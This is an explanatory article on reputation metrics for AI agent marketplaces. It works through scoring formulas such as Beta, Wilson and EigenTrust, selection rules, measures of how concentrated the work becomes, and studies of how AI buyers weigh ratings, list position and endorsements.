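# Reputation metrics for AI agents and their effects on access, power and resources

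## What a reputation metric is and what it can decide

A reputation metric for AI agents is a number or rank that a fixed rule computes from the record of an agent's past actions. An AI agent here means a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, selling or doing tasks, usually on someone's behalf. Agents have begun to hire and pay other agents that they know nothing about, and a metric lets them compare those agents' records, much as seller ratings help shoppers compare sellers on eBay. Some marketplaces also use the metric to decide whether an agent may offer its services at all and how large a job it may take.

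The way a marketplace scores reputation can decide which agent gets paid work. *AgentReputation* (2026), a design for a decentralised agent marketplace, gives the example of a buyer agent that needs a software security audit and has never dealt with either of the two candidates. The first candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, as judged by human experts. Its combined success rate is about 87% over 80 jobs. A system that keeps one overall score per agent will probably give the audit to the first candidate, which has no audits on its record. If the system keeps a separate score for each kind of work, and the buyer requires a record of expert-reviewed audits, the second candidate gets the job.

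### Reputation, trust and the parties to a score

The two candidates each have a reputation, which is the public record of an agent's past conduct. Trust is the buyer's private judgement of whether to rely on an agent for a given task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, defines reputation as "the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability" and trust as a private threshold, which whoever hands over the task sets to suit the context. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of what one buyer demands for a risky job. The paper also uses "trust" for the buyer's degree of belief that the agent will do the task as intended. The buyer hires an agent only if this belief clears the threshold.

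*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) illustrates the difference between trust and reputation with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation." Someone who says this knows something private, perhaps from direct dealings, that outweighs the public record. The paper also gives the example of a rope that looks rotten. People in a fire drill would refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window, but the same people would use it if trapped in a real fire, even though their estimate of the chance that it snaps is the same. A score can help a buyer estimate the chance of failure, but the decision also depends on what the buyer stands to lose and what its alternatives are.

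The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term trustworthiness for an agent's actual quality, which reputation systems are supposed to measure. These systems can underrate or overrate an agent. A capable agent that nobody has hired yet has no reputation, and an agent whose friends have padded its reviews has a better reputation than it deserves.

Any reputation score involves several parties. The owner is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that collects its gains. A rater is anyone whose feedback enters the score, and in agent markets the raters are often agents too. The operator runs the marketplace, registry or leaderboard and sets the scoring rule. Operators and buyers also need a selection rule for turning scores into choices. A buyer could always choose the top scorer, draw at random among all agents above a minimum score, or weigh the score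 against the price. Two markets with identical scores can distribute work very differently if their selection rules differ.

Records can vary in detail. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each entry include whether the task succeeded, how much time and computing it took, whether the agent met its deadline and respected its constraints, and how the buyer judged the result. A single rating also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of reputation in agent markets, therefore uses two quantities to describe an agent's standing: a level *F*, for how favourably others have judged it, and a maturity *M*, for how much evidence supports that judgement. The function *v*(*F*, *M*) gives the amount of business that others entrust to the agent, and is assumed never to fall when either quantity rises. If two agents have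 the same high rating, one from three jobs and one from three thousand, they have the same *F*, but the second has a higher *M* and can attract more work in the model.

### What a score allocates

A score can allocate access, resources and influence, and the three work differently.

Access means being listed, admitted or permitted. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, reputation scores first filter the candidates for a task. Agents that score above a threshold can then hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work, while agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions. Because access usually depends on thresholds, a small difference in score can decide the outcome for an agent near one but not for an agent far above it.

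Resources are work and income, and the data and computing power that income buys. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as a form of capital because its value comes from the future business it attracts. For resources, an agent's rank matters more than whether it meets a minimum score, because a job that goes to one agent does not go to another. An agent with a good score can lose income just because a rival's score has improved.

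Influence is the weight that an agent's own ratings and votes carry. *Trust and Persistence* (Buhler and Huhns, 2001), an early column on reputation among software agents, describes how Amazon shoppers mark whether a review helped them, and how reviewers they consistently find useful gain reputation and influence. In a similar system for agents, a high scorer has a larger say in everyone else's score, and therefore in who gets admitted and hired.

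Operators score developers along with their agents. The blockchain operator GateChain gives each agent a composite score based on engagement, service quality, compliance, momentum and the reputation of the agent's publisher, according to its *ERC-8004 Agent Registration and Reputation Service*. A new agent from a well-regarded developer thus starts with some reputation it has not earned. Buhler and Huhns expected that agents in commerce would inherit their owner's reputation, including the owner's credit rating, while agents that gather information would have to build their own. Jøsang cites economic work by Tadelis in which people inherit an initial reputation, good or bad, from a group they belong to. Leaderboards that rank AI models also serve as judgments of the companies that make them.

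### From seller ratings to agent registries

eBay, the auction site, ran one of the earliest and best-known reputation systems on the internet, in which buyers and sellers comment on each other after each transaction. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined a large set of eBay data from 1999. Users left feedback more than half the time, although they could have enjoyed everyone else's comments without writing any, and the feedback was almost always positive. A seller's profile did predict later performance, but eBay's own summary number, net feedback, was far from the best predictor available in the data. These are findings about people trading goods, and they already contain two problems that agent markets have inherited: raters who praise nearly everyone, and a headline number that wastes much of the information beneath it. File-sharing networks,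 in which users download directly from one another's computers, had no central site to collect ratings and needed another design. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a history of the field, dates their best-known metric, EigenTrust, which weights each user's opinion by that user's own standing, to 2003.

Buhler and Huhns argued in 2001 that a software agent needs a persistent and unique identity before it can have a reputation. They also hoped that reputation would keep out rogue agents, because an agent would have to serve the community long and usefully before it had enough influence to harm it. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory for tracking the reliability of each agent in a group, traces the formal models of the period: REGRET (2001) took account of social relations and context, FIRE (2004) combined several sources of trust, and TRAVOS (2006) used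 an agent's track record to estimate the probability that it would perform. Most of these models applied statistics or hand-written rules to categories of interaction that their designers had fixed in advance. Open markets between AI agents came two decades later, and they had a payment protocol before they had a reputation standard. Gatta and colleagues date the x402 protocol, which lets a program pay for data or computing over the web by itself, to May 2025. That August, a group of developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents' identities, feedback and independent checks. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer agent payments, puts its launch on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, sets out how a client locks up payment for a job until an evaluator approves the work or orders a refund.

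### Scores in use in 2026

The crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace for agents, OKX AI, in beta on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), developers list agents there with their services and prices, and agents post jobs for other agents to do. Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, either at once for a standard service or through an escrow contract for complex work. Each agent has a single persistent identity, and OKX says that its reputation builds up in one place whatever the size of the job or the method of payment. An agent that has answered thousands of tiny paid queries would therefore carry that history into a bid for a large project. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents* adds that 50 providers took part in an earlier closed beta. Early participants included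 CertiK, whose service assesses the security of a crypto wallet or token before an agent transacts, and GenLayer, which supplies a system for settling disputes between agents.

On OKX AI the record includes an agent's rating, sales and reviews, and outside developers have begun to sell judgements based on it. One hackathon entrant wrote on the project site HackQuest that its agent fetches these figures from OKX and sells a reputation audit based on them. Another service, listed in a software directory as Glama's *TrustLens*, charges 0.01 USDT, about one US cent, to assess whether a given OKX agent is worth hiring. It checks whether the reviews look authentic, whether ratings and sales are consistent, how fast the agent has been selling and whether its price is fair for the category, then returns a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade. A buyer that follows the grade relies on a second operator's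 scoring rule as well as on OKX's record.

*Agent Trust Score* (2026), from the smaller platform AbbaBaba, describes two versions of one metric, which the company computes from blockchain transactions and proof that the agent delivered. The first is a whole number with no upper limit. An agent needs a score of at least 10 to move from the test network to the live one, and the same score caps the value of the jobs it may take. The second version converts the first to a number from 0 to 1. The platform uses it to rank services when buyers search, which affects an agent's chance of getting work.

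ERC-8004 has spread the furthest, because any application can read from and write to its registries. According to Ethereum's page *AI agents*, the standard runs on 16 networks and was written by contributors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It provides raw feedback in a common format but doesn't specify how to use it, so two marketplaces can draw on the same record and favour different agents.

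### Measuring how unevenly the work falls

When scores steer work, the obvious thing to ask is how much of it ends up in a few hands. The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has everything. To compute it, take the gap between every pair of agents, add up the gaps, and divide by the number of agents times the total amount:

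*G* = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) ÷ (number of agents × total)

Suppose four agents share 100 jobs. If each gets 25, the gap between each pair of agents is zero, and so is the Gini coefficient, *G*. If they get 70, 20, 10 and 0, the six gaps are 50, 60, 70, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 220. Dividing by 4 × 100 = 400 gives *G* = 0.55. If one agent gets all 100 jobs, three gaps are 100 and the others are zero, so *G* = 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75. That is the maximum for four agents under the plain formula. For *n* agents the maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.99 for a hundred, so Gini figures from tiny and large markets are not quite comparable.

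*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a gig market in which 100 agents competed for jobs and each could hold several at once. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 when the market had a single kind of skill. It fell to 0.24 with 64 kinds and a separate reputation for each, because agents could find their own niches. The agents acted at random, so the results show what the market's rules can do by themselves, not how unequal OKX AI or any other live marketplace is.

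### The loop from record to record

In each round of the simulation, agents either bid for jobs or train. The platform ranks the bids by price and by the bidder's reputation for that type of task, then assigns the jobs. The quality of each agent's work changes its public reputation, which affects the ranking in the next round. Live marketplaces follow the same sequence with messier inputs. They calculate scores from past records, use a rule to choose based on those scores, and add a new entry to the record of whoever was chosen.

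Only the agent hired for a job gets a new entry in its record. If the buyer in the audit example hires the experienced debugger, that agent will have its first security audit on file, good or bad, and the specialist will still have 30. The next buyer will compare those two records without knowing how the specialist would have done on that job.

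## How a record becomes a score and a score becomes work

Changing either the scoring rule or the selection rule can move a job to a different agent, even if the quality of every agent's work stays the same.

In a hypothetical market, four agents offer the same service at the same price. Agent A has 180 good reviews out of 200, B has 19 out of 20, and C has 2 out of 2. D joined this morning and has no reviews.

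### From reviews to a number

The crudest score is the number of good reviews minus the number of bad ones, which is roughly how eBay's net feedback worked. It gives A 160 points, B 18, C 2 and D 0. An agent can get a high score by doing a lot of work, even if it does some of it badly. Miller's (2009) post for web programmers, *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. The second item scores 1,000 and the first scores 200, although only 55% of the second item's ratings are positive, against 60% of the first's.

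Dividing an agent's good reviews by its total reviews removes the reward for volume. A then scores 0.90, B 0.95 and C 1.00. D has no reviews, so its score is undefined. C ranks first with only two reviews, and a bad third review would drop it to 0.67, well below A and B.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, dealt with short records by starting every agent from the same assumption. Before any reviews arrive, every success rate between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. Each good review then makes the high rates more plausible, and each bad review the low ones. After *s* good reviews out of *n*, these beliefs follow a curve that statisticians call a Beta distribution. The score is the average of that distribution:

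Beta score = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

This has the same effect as giving every agent two imaginary reviews, one good and one bad. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good reviews and one bad one give 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. D starts at 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, C gets 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, A gets 181 ÷ 202 = 0.896 and B gets 20 ÷ 22 = 0.909, so B now ranks first. The imaginary reviews barely change A's score, because A has 200 real ones, but they lower C's by a quarter.

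Miller's own recommendation is more cautious and uses a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p*. Over *n* jobs, the rate that buyers observe, *p̂*, will fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time, and one standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Wilson's interval contains every value of *p* that is compatible in this sense with the observed *p̂*. The score is the lowest of them:

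Wilson score = [*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√((*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For an agent with a flawless record, the formula simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84). C has succeeded at both of its jobs, so it gets 2 ÷ 5.84 = 0.34. The score is low because an agent that succeeds only a third of the time could still do its first two jobs well. A gets 0.85 and B gets 0.76. D has no ratings, so Miller's code gives it 0.

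| Agent | Good reviews | Net count | Plain mean | Beta score | Wilson score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 200 | 160 | 0.90 | 0.896 | 0.85 |
| B | 19 of 20 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.76 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| D | none | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0 |

A good newcomer's wait depends heavily on the formula. An agent that starts with no reviews and never gets a bad one passes A after 1 review under the plain mean, 8 under the Beta score, 22 under the Wilson score and 161 under the net count.

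The best formula depends on what the score is for. A buyer who has one job to hand out and believes the reviews should use something like the Beta score, because only the chance that this job succeeds matters. The Wilson score is too pessimistic for that purpose because it is the bottom of a range. It makes more sense when a short record should be trusted less than a long one, for instance because an owner can arrange a handful of friendly reviews more easily than 200. It also keeps an agent's first few reviews from causing large jumps in a public ranking. According to Miller, sites such as Reddit, Yelp and Digg adopted the Wilson method.

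One weakness of the Beta score is the choice of imaginary reviews. Adding one good and one bad is fair in a market where half of all jobs fail. On eBay in 1999, though, almost all feedback was positive, so a newcomer at 0.5 would have looked very bad. Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, returned to the problem with a Bayesian method that he thought more flexible than his earlier one. In the usual Bayesian average, the operator chooses both how many imaginary reviews to add and what share of them are good. If the operator adds ten, nine of them good, A scores 0.900, B 0.933, C 0.917 and D 0.900. D, which has never done a job, ties with A, which has done 180 jobs well.

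Jøsang and Ismail also give old reviews less weight, since an agent's behaviour can change. Each time a new review arrives, a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of all the earlier ones. A factor of 1 keeps every review at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. With a factor of 0.9, even a very long record never weighs more than ten new reviews. At that factor, A's Beta score is 0.92 if its 20 bad reviews came first and 0.18 if they came last. Jøsang and Ismail also suggested giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions than on trivial ones. That would matter on a marketplace like OKX AI, which keeps one reputation for jobs of every size.

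### From numbers to choices

Suppose the marketplace publishes the Beta scores and every buyer hires the agent with the highest score. B gets all the work. Its lead over A is 0.013, much smaller than the uncertainty in B's true success rate, since the Beta distribution for 19 good reviews out of 20 has a standard deviation of 0.06. One more bad review would lower B's score to 20 ÷ 23 = 0.870, and every job would move to A.

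Under proportional choice, an agent's chance of getting a job is its score divided by the sum of all scores. The four scores add up to 3.055, so A's chance is 0.896 ÷ 3.055, or 29.3%. B's chance is only slightly higher, and even D gets about one job in six.

The softmax rule lies between these two. Its steepness, *k*, sets how strongly buyers respond to a difference in score:

chance of agent *i* = *e*^(*k* × score of *i*) ÷ (sum of *e*^(*k* × score) over all agents)

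At a steepness of 0, every agent has the same chance of being chosen, and at a very high steepness the leader gets almost all the work. At a steepness of 20, a score lead of 0.1 makes an agent *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen as its rival. The table gives each agent's percentage share of the work, the Gini coefficient of those shares, and the percentage of jobs that would succeed if the Beta scores were exactly right.

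| Selection rule | A | B | C | D | Gini | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 90.9 |
| Softmax, steepness 20 | 42.5 | 55.2 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 90.0 |
| Proportional | 29.3 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 0.11 | 79.9 |

Proportional choice spreads the work widely, but one job in five fails, about twice as many as under the other rules. D accounts for 8 of the 20 failures in every 100 jobs, but only because the formula assumes that an unknown agent fails half the time, and D might be excellent. The softmax rule produces less than one fewer successful job per hundred than always hiring the leader. Under it, A still gets plenty of work, but C and D get almost none.

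A steeper rule also makes one bad review more damaging. If B gets that extra bad review, its share falls from 29.8% to 28.8% under proportional choice, from 55% to 36% under the softmax rule, and from 100% to zero when buyers always hire the leader.

The results of proportional choice depend on the scale of the score. For display, Jøsang and Ismail stretch their score to run from −1 to 1, so that a neutral agent gets 0. On that scale, proportional choice gives A 37.5% of the work, B 38.8%, C 23.7% and D nothing, even though nothing about the agents has changed. The softmax rule depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. Doubling the length of the scale changes the shares, but halving the steepness cancels this out.

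The scoring formula and the selection rule also interact. If the marketplace publishes Wilson scores instead, buyers who always hire the top-scoring agent give all their work to A. Buyers who choose in proportion to score give A 43% of their work, B 39%, C 18% and D nothing. Buyers who follow a softmax rule with a steepness of 20 give A 85% and B 15%. An operator can therefore halve or double some agents' income by replacing the scoring formula without changing the selection rule.

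The softmax rule can describe a market even if no buyer chooses at random. Suppose each buyer adds private considerations to the public score and hires the agent with the highest total. If those considerations vary across buyers according to a Gumbel distribution, the market as a whole divides its work exactly as the softmax formula predicts. Economists call this the logit model, which *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. The steepness measures how much the public score counts relative to buyers' private reasons, and so how much hiring depends on reputation rather than trust.

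That paper also models a two-stage market, in which an AI system decides which products customers see and the customers then choose among them according to their own preferences. The same can happen when an assistant draws up a shortlist of agents and its owner picks one. Suppose the assistant draws two of the four agents by the softmax rule above, and the owner, who can't tell them apart, tosses a coin. A then gets 47.9% of the jobs, B 48.6% and C 3.4%. The shortlist removes nearly all of B's advantage over A but helps C very little, and D appears on about one shortlist in 2,000.

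### Weighing the raters: EigenTrust

The formulas above count every review equally, whoever wrote it. Jøsang and Ismail proposed discounting each review according to the rater's own record. They split a record of *r* good and *s* bad reviews into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Belief is *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder. They multiply the belief and disbelief from a rater's reviews by the belief in that rater, and add the rest to the uncertainty. Ten good reviews count as 4 if the rater has eight good reviews and no bad ones, as 1.4 if it has only two good reviews, and as nothing if it has no record.

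A rater's weight depends on its ratings from other raters, whose own weights depend on ratings from others again, possibly including the first rater. EigenTrust resolves this circularity by calculating all the weights together. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes its design for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a fake file. Each computer on such a network, called a peer, both supplies files and rates the peers that supply it, much as an AI agent may both sell and buy.

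Peer *i* first counts its satisfactory downloads from each peer *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It then sets any negative tally to zero and divides each tally by the sum of them all. Each rater's scores therefore add up to one, however many files it has downloaded, so a malicious peer can't give its friends ratings as high as it likes. If one client had written all the reviews of A, B, C and D, its tallies of 160, 18, 2 and 0 would become 0.889, 0.100, 0.011 and 0. These are shares of good business, not success rates, so A's volume puts it far ahead.

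The division loses some information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A rater gives zero both to a peer that served it badly and to a peer it has never dealt with. A rater that has dealt only with mediocre peers still distributes its whole unit of trust among them.

In the next step each peer asks the peers it trusts what they think of everyone else, and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the share of trust that *i* gives to *j*, then the trust of *i* in some third peer *k* is:

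*t*(*i*, *k*) = sum over all *j* of *c*(*i*, *j*) × *c*(*j*, *k*)

Peers can then ask the friends of their friends, and so on. Each round multiplies the previous result by the same table of trust shares. After enough rounds the results stop changing, and every peer arrives at the same list of values, whatever opinions it started with. That list is the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the algorithm its name.

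EigenTrust scores can be worked out by hand for three agents, P, Q and R. P gives three quarters of its trust to Q and one quarter to R. Q has dealt only with P and gives it all its trust. R splits its trust evenly between P and Q. Each agent starts with one third of the total and passes on what it holds in those proportions. P receives all of Q's third and half of R's, which makes 0.50. Q receives three quarters of P's third and half of R's, or 0.42, and R receives 0.08. Repeating this step brings the values to 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12, where they stay. R ends up with a low score, so its opinion of the others carries little weight. Because each score is a share of a total that is always 1, one agent's score can only rise if another's falls.

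Another way to picture the scores is as a random walk between peers. At each step, the walker chooses the next peer at random according to the current peer's trust shares. A peer's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run.

A group of peers that trust only one another would trap such a walker for ever and collect all the trust in the network. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with a few pre-trusted peers, for example the designers of the network. In every round, a fixed fraction *a* of all trust goes to those peers directly, and only the rest flows along the ratings:

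new trust = (1 − *a*) × (trust passed on through ratings) + *a* × (share of the pre-trusted peers)

Pre-trusted peers also receive the trust of any peer that has no opinions yet, and the calculation starts from them. If R were the only pre-trusted agent in the small example, and *a* were 0.2, R's score would rise from 0.12 to 0.28 without any new ratings. Voting systems built on reputation have inherited this influence. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled after fewer than ten rounds.

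EigenTrust's designers simulated a network in which 40% of peers were malicious and colluded by rating one another highly. About 87% of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust scores. Good peers caused many of the remaining failures, since the simulation had them pass on a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. Peers could also mix the global score with their own experience, in any proportion, to avoid a source that had treated them badly but served everyone else well.

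Kamvar and colleagues worried that a good score would bring a peer more downloads, which would bring more good ratings and a still better score. They tested this on a simulated network of 20 honest peers and measured each peer's share of the uploads after 20 rounds of requests. In one version, each peer downloaded from the most trusted peer that had the file. In another, each peer had a fixed 10% chance of picking a source whose trust was still zero, and otherwise picked among the responding peers with probability proportional to their trust. They compared both versions with a network without scores, where peers picked sources at random.

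When requests always went to the most trusted peer, one peer was on its way to serving nearly every request it could answer, and it was a different peer each time the experiment was run. Under proportional choice, the busiest peer served 8% of requests, compared with 5% under an equal split, and the overall distribution stayed close to that of the network without scores. The reserved 10% let newcomers prove themselves, since proportional choice never picks a peer with zero trust. The 10% figure was chosen from experience. A larger share would have sent more requests to malicious peers, which may also have zero trust.

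Proportional choice also kept out fake files at least as well as the other rule, although it doubled the failures in the table for A to D, because the two systems score bad agents differently. EigenTrust pushes bad peers close to zero, so a proportional rule rarely picks them. The Beta score puts an unknown agent at 0.5 and a rather poor one not far below, so a proportional rule picks both quite often. An operator who wants to spread work out without causing more failures therefore needs scores that separate bad agents sharply from good ones, or a rule that favors high scores more strongly. The 20 peers in the load experiment were also all honest, so sharing the work among them caused no extra failures.

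Besides selection, Kamvar and colleagues suggested using the scores to encourage file sharing by rewarding trusted peers with more bandwidth or connections to other reputable peers. Sharing was already very uneven without scores. On Gnutella, a popular file-sharing network of the time, fewer than 7% of peers supplied over half of the files, and as many as a quarter shared none.

### How AI buyers weigh ratings

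On a marketplace for agents, the buyer is often also an AI agent. It reads a list of offers and picks one without being given a formula such as softmax, so its selection rule has to be inferred from its choices.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, tests what influences an AI agent's purchases in a mock online shop called ACES, the Agentic e-CommercE Simulator. The agent sees a page with eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one. Between trials, the researchers shuffle the products' positions, slightly change their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attach badges that mark a product as "sponsored", as the shop's "overall pick" or as low in stock. Because positions are assigned at random, a product's better sales in the top row can't be due to its quality.

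They then fitted a logit model, which is the softmax rule with several inputs in place of one score. Each product's appeal is the sum of terms for its row and column, its badges, the logarithm of its price, its star rating, the logarithm of its number of reviews, and a constant for the product itself. They used between 3,700 and 4,000 choices for each model. A coefficient is the amount by which appeal rises when an input rises by one, and raising *e* to that power gives the factor by which the odds of a sale are multiplied.

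| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for rating (per star) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Odds multiply by, for 0.1 star more | 1.63 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Coefficient for log of review count | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| Odds multiply by, for twice the reviews | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Coefficient for top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Odds multiply by, for top row instead of bottom | 3.40 | 2.84 | 1.41 |

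If a product sells in 10% of trials, a rating 0.1 star higher raises that to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. A seller could instead use the extra tenth of a star to raise the price without losing sales, by about a third with Claude Sonnet 4, a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two thirds with GPT-4.1. If five stars correspond to a score of 1.0, the rating coefficients are equivalent to softmax steepnesses of 24.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 26.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.5 for GPT-4.1, all higher than the 20 used in the example of A to D.

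Reviews counted for much less than stars. For all three models, a tenth of a star was worth about as much as tripling the number of reviews. Suppose such a buyer saw A, B and C as listings with 4.5, 4.75 and 5 stars, at the same price and in equally good positions. A has ten times as many reviews as B, which is worth about 0.21 stars, but B leads by 0.25. A has a hundred times as many reviews as C, which is worth about 0.42 stars, but C leads by 0.5. Roughly, then, all three models would buy from C most often, between 40% and 46% of the time, and from A least. An AI buyer would make the same mistake as the plain mean, though less drastically. This estimate takes the statistical model far from the data behind it. The products in ACES are household goods such as toothpaste, some with more than 40,000 reviews, and a buyer might become suspicious of a listing with two. The statistical model can't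 handle D, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Position on the page could outweigh a large difference in reputation. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had the same effect as adding a quarter of a star to its rating or multiplying its number of reviews by 19. The same move was equivalent to about four times as many reviews for GPT-4.1 and twice as many for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The column also mattered, and the best positions differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and five times as often in the second or third column of the top row, but the top left corner brought only half that gain.

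In some cases the shop's endorsement had an even larger effect. An "overall pick" badge raised a product's share of purchases from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "sponsored" tag lowered sales slightly with all three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the endorsement had about the same effect as an extra third of a star in customer ratings, which most sellers would struggle to earn.

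Agents that hire other agents will often read a plain data feed without page layout or pictures. Besbes and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ranked text list, and the effects of order and endorsement remained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement, but some of the position effect remained. An owner can thus adjust how its agent weighs a seller's reputation against price, but has much less control over how the order of offers affects the agent's choice.

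The wording of an offer can also shift choices, even when the seller's record stays the same. The researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, then reran the trials. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the cases there was no significant change, but in the rest the gains were often large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover.

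All three models date from 2025, and a new version of a model could redistribute sales among the same products. A later poster from Besbes and colleagues adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and finds effects in the same direction. The models favour cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products, respond strongly to the shop's endorsement and choose products tagged as sponsored less often. They differ in which positions they favour. The poster doesn't give coefficients, so it doesn't show whether newer models give reputation more weight.

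*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses measurements like these to simulate a market of AI buyers with a softmax rule. Its position effects add up to 1.30, of which 0.90 comes from ACES, while differences in quality and price between products span only about 0.15. At the paper's steepness of 1, the best position multiplies a product's odds by 3.7, and the best combination of quality and price multiplies them by 1.16. List order therefore almost determines what these simulated buyers choose. This result follows from the paper's inputs, though, and order affects other buyers much less.

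*A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 audit, found that AI shoppers picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other signals were weak. A good position was worth a price difference of at most 3.2% for price-sensitive models, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, whose choices hardly depended on price.

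## How early leads grow, and what stops them

An agent that wins a job gets a review, and the review makes the next job easier to win. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and Robert Merton described it among scientists in 1968 as the Matthew effect. The lead may not reflect merit. In the load experiment by Kamvar and colleagues, for example, a different honest peer took the lead in each run.

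### An urn with two agents

Suppose agents E and F do equally good work. An urn holds one red ball for E and one blue ball for F. For each job, the buyer draws a ball at random, hires the agent of that colour, and puts the ball back with a new one of the same colour, which stands for the review of that job. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn.

E has an even chance of getting the first job. If E gets it, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so E's chance of the second job is two in three. If E wins again, its chance of the third is three in four. E therefore gets all of the first three jobs with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice as likely as if a fair coin decided each job. After any number of jobs, every possible split is equally likely, so after 100 jobs a split of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50. The shares eventually settle, because adding one ball to thousands hardly changes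 the proportions, but they can settle at any value. On average, the agent that wins the first job ends up with two thirds of the work.

Here each agent's chance is proportional to its record. Buyers may respond more weakly or more strongly than that, which a power *g* can express:

chance of E = *R*^*g* ÷ (*R*^*g* + *B*^*g*)

*R* and *B* are the numbers of red and blue balls. The table gives E's chance of getting the next job after an unbroken run of wins.

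| E's record | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win | 58.6% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 2 wins | 63.4% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 9 wins | 76.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| Long run | equal shares | any split | one agent gets all further work |

The trailing agent catches up if the power is below 1, but if it is above 1, one of the two agents eventually gets every remaining job. At a power of 2, the agent that gets the first job has a 54% chance of getting every later one.

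The AI shoppers that Besbes and colleagues tested respond less than proportionally to review counts. In their fitted model, the coefficient on the logarithm of the review count corresponds to *g*, and it was below 1 for all three AI models. Review counts alone would not lock in a winner among such buyers, but a shop can increase the leader's advantage by listing its best seller first. Suppose a shop sells two equally good products and always shows the one with more sales in the top row and the other in the bottom row. If the top row multiplies the odds of a sale by *m*, the leader's advantage stops growing when the ratio of sales, *x*, satisfies *x* = *m* × *x*^*g*. The leader then outsells the other product by about 2 to 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 to 1 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 55 to 1 with GPT-4.1. The last figure extrapolates a long way from the fitted model, and a small error in *g* would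 change it a lot.

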